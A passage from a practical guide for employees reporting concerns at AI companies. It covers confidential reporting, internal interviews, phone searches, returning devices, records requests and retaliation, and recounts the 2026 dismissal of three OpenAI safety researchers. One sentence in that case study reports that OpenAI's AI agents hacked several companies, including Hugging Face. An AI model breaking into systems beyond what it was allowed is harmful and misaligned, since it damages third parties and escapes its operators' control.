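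If the company dismisses an anonymous whistleblower, she also has to show that it knew or suspected she was the author. California's section 1102.5 helps because it covers retaliation by an employer that *believes* an employee has reported a violation to the government. Records of the company's leak search might show that it suspected her. If the security team looked up Mara's file access on 3 November and her manager dismissed her on the 10th, her lawyer could demand the records of that search. The EU Directive protects people who report anonymously and suffer retaliation after someone identifies them, if they meet its other conditions. It lets member states decide whether organisations and authorities must accept anonymous reports.

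The best choice depends on facts the whistleblower can usually establish before she reports:

| Fact | What it favours |
|---|---|
| She has already raised the problem with her manager | Named or confidential, since he will probably suspect her anyway |
| Hundreds of people know the same facts | Anonymous, since the company would struggle to narrow them down |
| The company's own records prove the point | Anonymous or confidential, since the case doesn't depend on her word |
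| The case rests on a conversation she heard | Named or confidential, since an investigator will need to question her |
| Losing her job could force her to leave the country | Confidential or anonymous |
| The recipient has a legal duty to protect her name | Confidential |

A whistleblower can start anonymously and give her name later, but she can't take it back once the company has it, so starting anonymously is safer when she is unsure.

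The first row matters most for Mara because her manager, Owen, already knows that she questioned the published figure. If she reported anonymously, Owen could probably still identify her and retaliate, and the regulator wouldn't know whom to ask for help. She would do better to report confidentially through her lawyer and to keep her note of the October meeting, which may help show that Owen had reason to suspect her.

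## Responding to an investigation, suspension or departure

Even a confidential report may start a search for its author, and Owen would suspect Mara first. Suppose that on Tuesday 17 November the security team invites her to a meeting that starts in twenty minutes. By lunchtime she may be back at her desk or sent home without her laptop. The table gives the usual order of events, though a company can skip or combine steps.

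| Stage | What to do | What to put in writing | What to leave to a lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert or complaint | Carry on with normal work | A private note of who asked what, and when | Whether to tell the company she has made a report |
| Interview | Answer truthfully or decline to answer | A short account of the questions and answers | Any question about who wrote the report |
| Request for a personal phone | Keep it locked and delete nothing | A request for the exact messages and dates the company wants | What to show, if anything |
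| Suspension | Stop logging in | A request for the reason, the likely length and a contact | A letter asking the company to preserve records |
| Return of devices | Hand them over without wiping them | A list of the items and a request for a receipt | Any company documents she still has |
| Dismissal | Ask for the reason | Her own record of the reason, and a request for the company's | Claims and deadlines |
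| Exit papers | Take them away unsigned | A request for time to read them | Any term that limits what she may say, or to whom |

### Before access ends

A company that suspects a leak has good reason to cut off an employee's access before explaining why, because an employee with warning could copy or delete files. Staff usually sign in to mail, chat and documents through one account, so an administrator can block access to all of them at once.

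Mara should therefore prepare on an ordinary working day. She needs her own employment contract, share agreements, pay slips and any immigration papers at home, and her lawyer's number on paper. She should check that her share account, health insurance and pension have her personal email address, since she couldn't read a password reset sent to her work address after a suspension. If her private number is on the company's phone plan, she should move it to her own.

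She should also stop keeping tax returns, family photographs and personal passwords on the work laptop. If she has an H-1B visa, which is for specialist workers, she should ask an immigration lawyer now about the grace period of up to 60 days after a dismissal. She can do all of this without opening a confidential file.

### The interview

Mara can ask who will attend, what the interview is about, and whether the company suspects her or sees her as a witness. She can also ask to postpone it until she has had advice. A private American employer can usually refuse, and may dismiss someone who won't take part. Unionized workers can generally bring a representative to an interview that might lead to discipline, but few AI researchers are unionized.

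If a company lawyer runs the interview, he should begin by explaining that he represents the company and that any privilege belongs to it. American lawyers call this an Upjohn warning, after a 1981 Supreme Court case. The company can later give Mara's answers to a regulator or prosecutor, even if she objects.

The hardest question in an interview is whether she wrote the report. Lying would give the company a separate reason to dismiss her and damage her credibility as a witness, but declining to answer may confirm its suspicion. Her lawyer should help her prepare a truthful reply beforehand, such as "I'd like to take advice before I answer questions about reports to anyone." If she can't remember a detail, such as why she opened a file at 9.14 one morning, she should say so rather than guess.

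The interviewer may tell her to keep the conversation confidential. She can ask for that instruction in writing. It can't lawfully stop her from talking to her own lawyer or the SEC. In 2015 the SEC fined KBR, an engineering company, $130,000 for making witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement that threatened discipline if they discussed their interviews without permission.

Afterwards Mara should write a full note at home. If her lawyer agrees, she can also send the personnel department a short message from her personal account, so that she keeps a copy if she loses access:

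> At today's meeting you asked why I opened the biological-risk results in September. I said I had opened them as part of my work on the trials. I asked which policy you thought I had broken, and you said you would check. Please send me the policy and any further questions in writing. I am keeping everything that may be relevant.

The message leaves out the results themselves. She should correct any part of it that doesn't match what happened, because the interviewer probably took notes too.

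### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Over the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked into several companies, most seriously Hugging Face, a software company. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, examine its internal records of the hack. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. His colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

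On 1 September, The Information published an article about security concerns over Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly improved performance but made its reasoning less visible to people. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), summarising reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and suspected three safety researchers of passing design details to an outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. That month, its security team called the three into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their Signal chats.

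Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that OpenAI found disappearing messages turned on in three employees' chats with Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood. OpenAI dismissed all three employees around 1 October. Korbak, one of them, says that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

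All three described their dismissals in posts on X, which Forlini and NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quote:

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's response |
|---|---|---|
| Mikita Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply a leak | He never shared the company's intellectual property, and the reason was a pretext |
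| Tomek Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing |
| Jasmine Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and IT didn't complete her request to remove it |

OpenAI denies retaliating. It told NPR that the three had violated its policies more than once, and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it didn't link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI also shared an internal memo with NPR in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room, which had given the company recent reason to worry about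 security.

On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. They denied leaking to The Information and warned that the dismissals were making their former colleagues afraid to speak. They also worried that OpenAI would use the case to restrict outside auditors. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations and was still committed to outside evaluation.

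Even if everything the three say is true, the law may not protect their contact with outsiders. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who pointed out that California law doesn't protect whistleblowers who report to private groups or the press. Bullock thought the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety organisations. He was writing before the three had given their accounts, and he withheld judgment on whether the dismissals were right.

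Nolan reports that California's attorney general issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI the same week. An employee who told the attorney general's office about a suspected legal violation would have had much stronger protection than one who told Redwood. The three had also campaigned inside OpenAI for AI systems that outsiders could scrutinise. If any of them had reported a legal violation to a manager, and OpenAI dismissed them partly because of that report, they might have a claim even if they had also broken a policy.

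On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas asked OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. According to Constantin, they also asked what the three had shared, with whom, why that justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They wanted answers by 13 November.

Those questions cover most of what remains in dispute. OpenAI's public statements don't identify the information involved or the rules it says the three researchers broke, so outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were justified. The company may be unable to publish the details without exposing the secrets it wants to protect, but it could have given each researcher those details privately, which Korbak says it didn't do.

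### Permissions to get in writing

If Wang's account is right, her unfinished IT request explains how she could still open the inbox. That doesn't establish whether or why she opened it after the recruiting work ended. The mailbox's log might show when someone used her access, and her request to IT would show that she had tried to give it up.

Someone who notices old access should stop using it, ask IT to remove it and follow up if nothing happens:

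> On 3 November I asked you to remove my access to [executive]'s inbox, which I no longer need for recruiting (request [number]). I still have access today. Please remove it and confirm when you have done so. I have copied in [manager].

An employee who loses her account will lose access to the message about her request, but the company will still have it. She can write the request number and dates in her notes at home without copying anything confidential. Her lawyer can then ask for the record.

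Korbak's account shows why people who deal with outside evaluators need written permission as well as a job description. Their manager should email them the name of the outside organisation, the subjects and documents they may discuss, the channel to use and the date the permission ends. Permission to explain an agent's logs to METR, for example, might not cover discussing the model's design. Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information in the OpenAI case concerned the architecture of the company's infrastructure.

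If the manager gives permission in a corridor, the researcher can confirm it by email the same day:

> To confirm what we agreed today, I may discuss the incident logs and our monitoring methods with METR until 30 November, using the shared channel. I will check with you before discussing model design or sending any other document. Please tell me if I have misunderstood.

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal.

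Researchers should use a company-approved channel for any contact the company has approved, and they should keep the messages. A disappearing chat may look suspicious, and it destroys the best evidence that a researcher stayed within the rules. This advice doesn't apply to a confidential report to a regulator, which doesn't need a manager's permission.

### A request for a personal phone

A private employer has no police power to search a personal phone, so it normally needs the owner's consent or a court order, but it may threaten to dismiss an employee who refuses.

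Section 980 of California's Labor Code limits this pressure. It forbids most employer demands to see a worker's personal social media, which it defines broadly enough to include text messages and email. An employer may still request material it reasonably believes is relevant to an investigation of misconduct. Mara's company could therefore argue that it may ask for particular Signal messages about a leak, but it would be harder to justify reading everything on her phone. The section also bars employers from punishing a worker for refusing a demand that violates it. Mara's lawyer should check whether the company's demand does so, and whether she agreed to inspections under a personal-device policy.

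An employee's consent to account access may not protect the employer if it was given under pressure. In 2009 a New Jersey jury found against a restaurant company whose managers had used an employee's password to read a private MySpace group. She had given them the password because she feared trouble if she refused.

Mara's phone contains her messages to her lawyer, and if she shows them to the company she could lose privilege over them. It may also hold the names of colleagues who spoke to her in confidence. She can say, "I won't delete anything, and my lawyer will reply to your request." Her lawyer could then offer the relevant messages, or propose that an independent examiner search the phone for agreed names and dates. If the company owns the phone, she should expect to hand it over with its passcode.

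### Suspension and litigation holds

Once the company suspends Mara, she should stop trying to log in, even if one account still works. The company may have forgotten to close it, but that doesn't give her permission to use it. She also shouldn't ask a colleague to fetch a file for her, because the colleague could lose their job too.

A whistleblower may receive a litigation hold, an instruction to keep anything relevant to an expected lawsuit or investigation. Companies often send one to everyone who might have evidence, so receiving one doesn't necessarily mean she is a suspect. The hold may cover messages on her own phone as well as her work files. She should acknowledge it, turn off automatic deletion and ask her lawyer about anything unclear. Even without a hold notice, she mustn't delete relevant material once she expects a lawsuit.

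The company has to preserve evidence too, but its IT team may not realise that Mara's laptop matters, and might erase it and give it to a new employee within weeks. Her lawyer can ask the company to keep the laptop, her mailbox and the records of the investigation, including who started it, what prompted it, which employees it covered and what Owen told the investigators. Those records could show that the security team looked only at Mara, although five other people had seen the raw result.

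### Returning a laptop without wiping it

People often want to clear their private files from a laptop before they return it, but erasing data can lead to a lawsuit. Jacob Citrin, who had decided to leave his job and start a competing business, ran a secure-erase program on his work laptop before returning it. His employer said the program had destroyed files it had no copies of, including evidence of misconduct. In 2006 a federal appeals court let the employer sue him under the federal hacking law, even though his contract allowed him to "return or destroy" confidential data when he left.

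Mara should return the laptop as it is. She can list each item and its serial number, ask for a signed receipt, and use tracked delivery if she has to post it. If she is still signed in to a personal account on the laptop, she can usually end that session from her own phone. She mustn't use a remote-erase feature, which would delete the company's files as well.

She can ask the company in writing to return her photographs and personal papers. If the laptop might contain messages to her lawyer, the lawyer should tell the company straight away, ideally before anyone examines the laptop, that she claims privilege over them, and ask it not to read them. Under *Holmes*, this may not work at all.

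Many companies also ask departing staff to certify that they have returned or deleted all confidential information. If Mara has a photograph of the chat, she can't truthfully sign, and deleting the photograph first would destroy evidence. Her lawyer can write to the company, hold the photograph while the two sides discuss it, and work out how the courts' tests for copied documents apply.

### Asking for records under privacy law

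Mara doesn't have to sue to get some of the company's records about her. The table compares three kinds of request.

| Request | Normal deadline | What it may produce | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access request in the EU or Britain | One month, or up to three for complex requests | Emails about the worker, monitoring records, and details of who received the data | Other people's privacy, trade secrets and legal privilege |
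| California privacy request | 45 days, or up to 90 | Personal information the company has collected, including some activity records | Legal privilege and other exceptions |
| California personnel file request | 30 days | Records about the worker's performance or any grievance | Excludes some investigation records, and the right pauses during a related lawsuit |

These requests cover information about the person making them, so Mara couldn't use one to get the raw trial results just because she had worked on them. But she might get an email in which Owen called her a troublemaker, or a record of when the security team searched her activity. Someone in Wang's position could ask for the IT request with her name on it.

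A narrow request is harder for a company to dismiss as excessive and easier to check for gaps. Instead of asking for everything, a European colleague of Mara's could write:

> Please send me a copy of my personal data from 1 September to 30 November 2026, including records of any monitoring or investigation of me, and messages about me between [manager], [security officer] and the personnel department. Please also tell me who received this data and how long you will keep it.

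In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a patient could get a first copy of his records free of charge, even though he wanted them for a possible claim against his dentist. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting organisations refuse requests from people who misuse the right of access for purposes other than data protection. A worker should check whether that change has become law before mentioning a dispute in an access request.

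The company may send heavily redacted pages or claim that the investigation is privileged. A European worker can complain to the data protection authority, and a Californian worker to the state's privacy agency. Neither complaint extends the deadline for a retaliation claim, so a worker shouldn't wait for the documents before asking a lawyer about suing. The risk of alerting the company matters less once it has dismissed her.

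### Exit agreements

The non-disparagement agreement that Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign in 2024 would have bound him for life, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI gave departing staff 60 days to sign or lose their equity. The company could also exclude them from the events where they could sell their shares.

Kokotajlo kept his freedom to speak, but he had to risk the money before he knew the company would back down. Most people can't afford to do that, and press coverage might not help the next person. Before any dispute, Mara should check her share agreement to find out what the company can take back and when.

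If the company offers her money to leave, she shouldn't sign the agreement in the meeting. California employers must tell departing staff that they may consult a lawyer about a separation agreement, and give them at least five business days to do so. They also can't make her give up legal claims in exchange for wages she has already earned.

A whistleblower who is offered an exit agreement should have her lawyer check it for terms that release her legal claims, forbid criticism or keep the agreement itself secret. The agreement should state that she may still report to government agencies and answer their questions. She should get advice before resigning, because courts usually treat a resignation as a dismissal only if the worker proves that the company made conditions intolerable.

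### Retaliation months later

Even if the security team finds nothing wrong and Mara goes back to work, she could still face retaliation. Tech Worker Handbook warns that some employers have waited many quarters to retaliate, until workers no longer expected it. The handbook also warns that an investigation can spread to people who only witnessed a problem, so Ines may need her own record.

Since 2024, California law has presumed retaliation if an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of a report that section 1102.5 protects, though the employer can rebut the presumption. If Mara's lawyer sent the report on 26 October, the presumption would cover a dismissal up to 24 January. If she were refused a promotion in March, the presumption wouldn't apply, and she would need other evidence that the report contributed to the decision.

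At an AI company, retaliation may not look like discipline. A manager could cut a researcher's computing budget, withdraw her access to unreleased models, refuse permission to publish a paper or stop inviting her to launch reviews. Each has plausible business reasons, so Mara should record how the company treated other people at the time. Part of her record might read:

| Date | What happened | Reason given | Useful comparison |
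|---|---|---|---|
| 17 November 2026 | Security interviewed me about the raw results | "Routine check" | I don't know whether it interviewed the other five people |
| 2 December 2026 | Owen removed me from launch reviews | Too many reviewers | Two newer reviewers stayed |
| 9 March 2027 | I received no new share grant | Smaller budget | Ines told me that she received one |

She should keep this record at home and add each event on the day it happens. She can also note her ratings and responsibilities from before the report, which will make any change easier to prove. If Owen gives her a reason aloud, she can ask him to confirm it by email. She shouldn't search personnel files or colleagues' calendars for comparisons, because her lawyer can demand those records later.

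Retaliation can continue after Mara leaves. The Tech Worker Handbook says some employers hire firms to attack a worker's reputation and credibility, and suggests warning friends, relatives and former partners to be careful about who they talk to. If a recruiter withdraws an offer after calling Owen, Mara should write down the recruiter's name, the date and the exact words.

A worker generally has three years to sue under section 1102.5, but only one year to complain to California's Labor Commissioner, and some federal deadlines are much shorter. Each act of retaliation may have its own deadline, so Mara should send her lawyer each new entry when she writes it, even if it seems minor.
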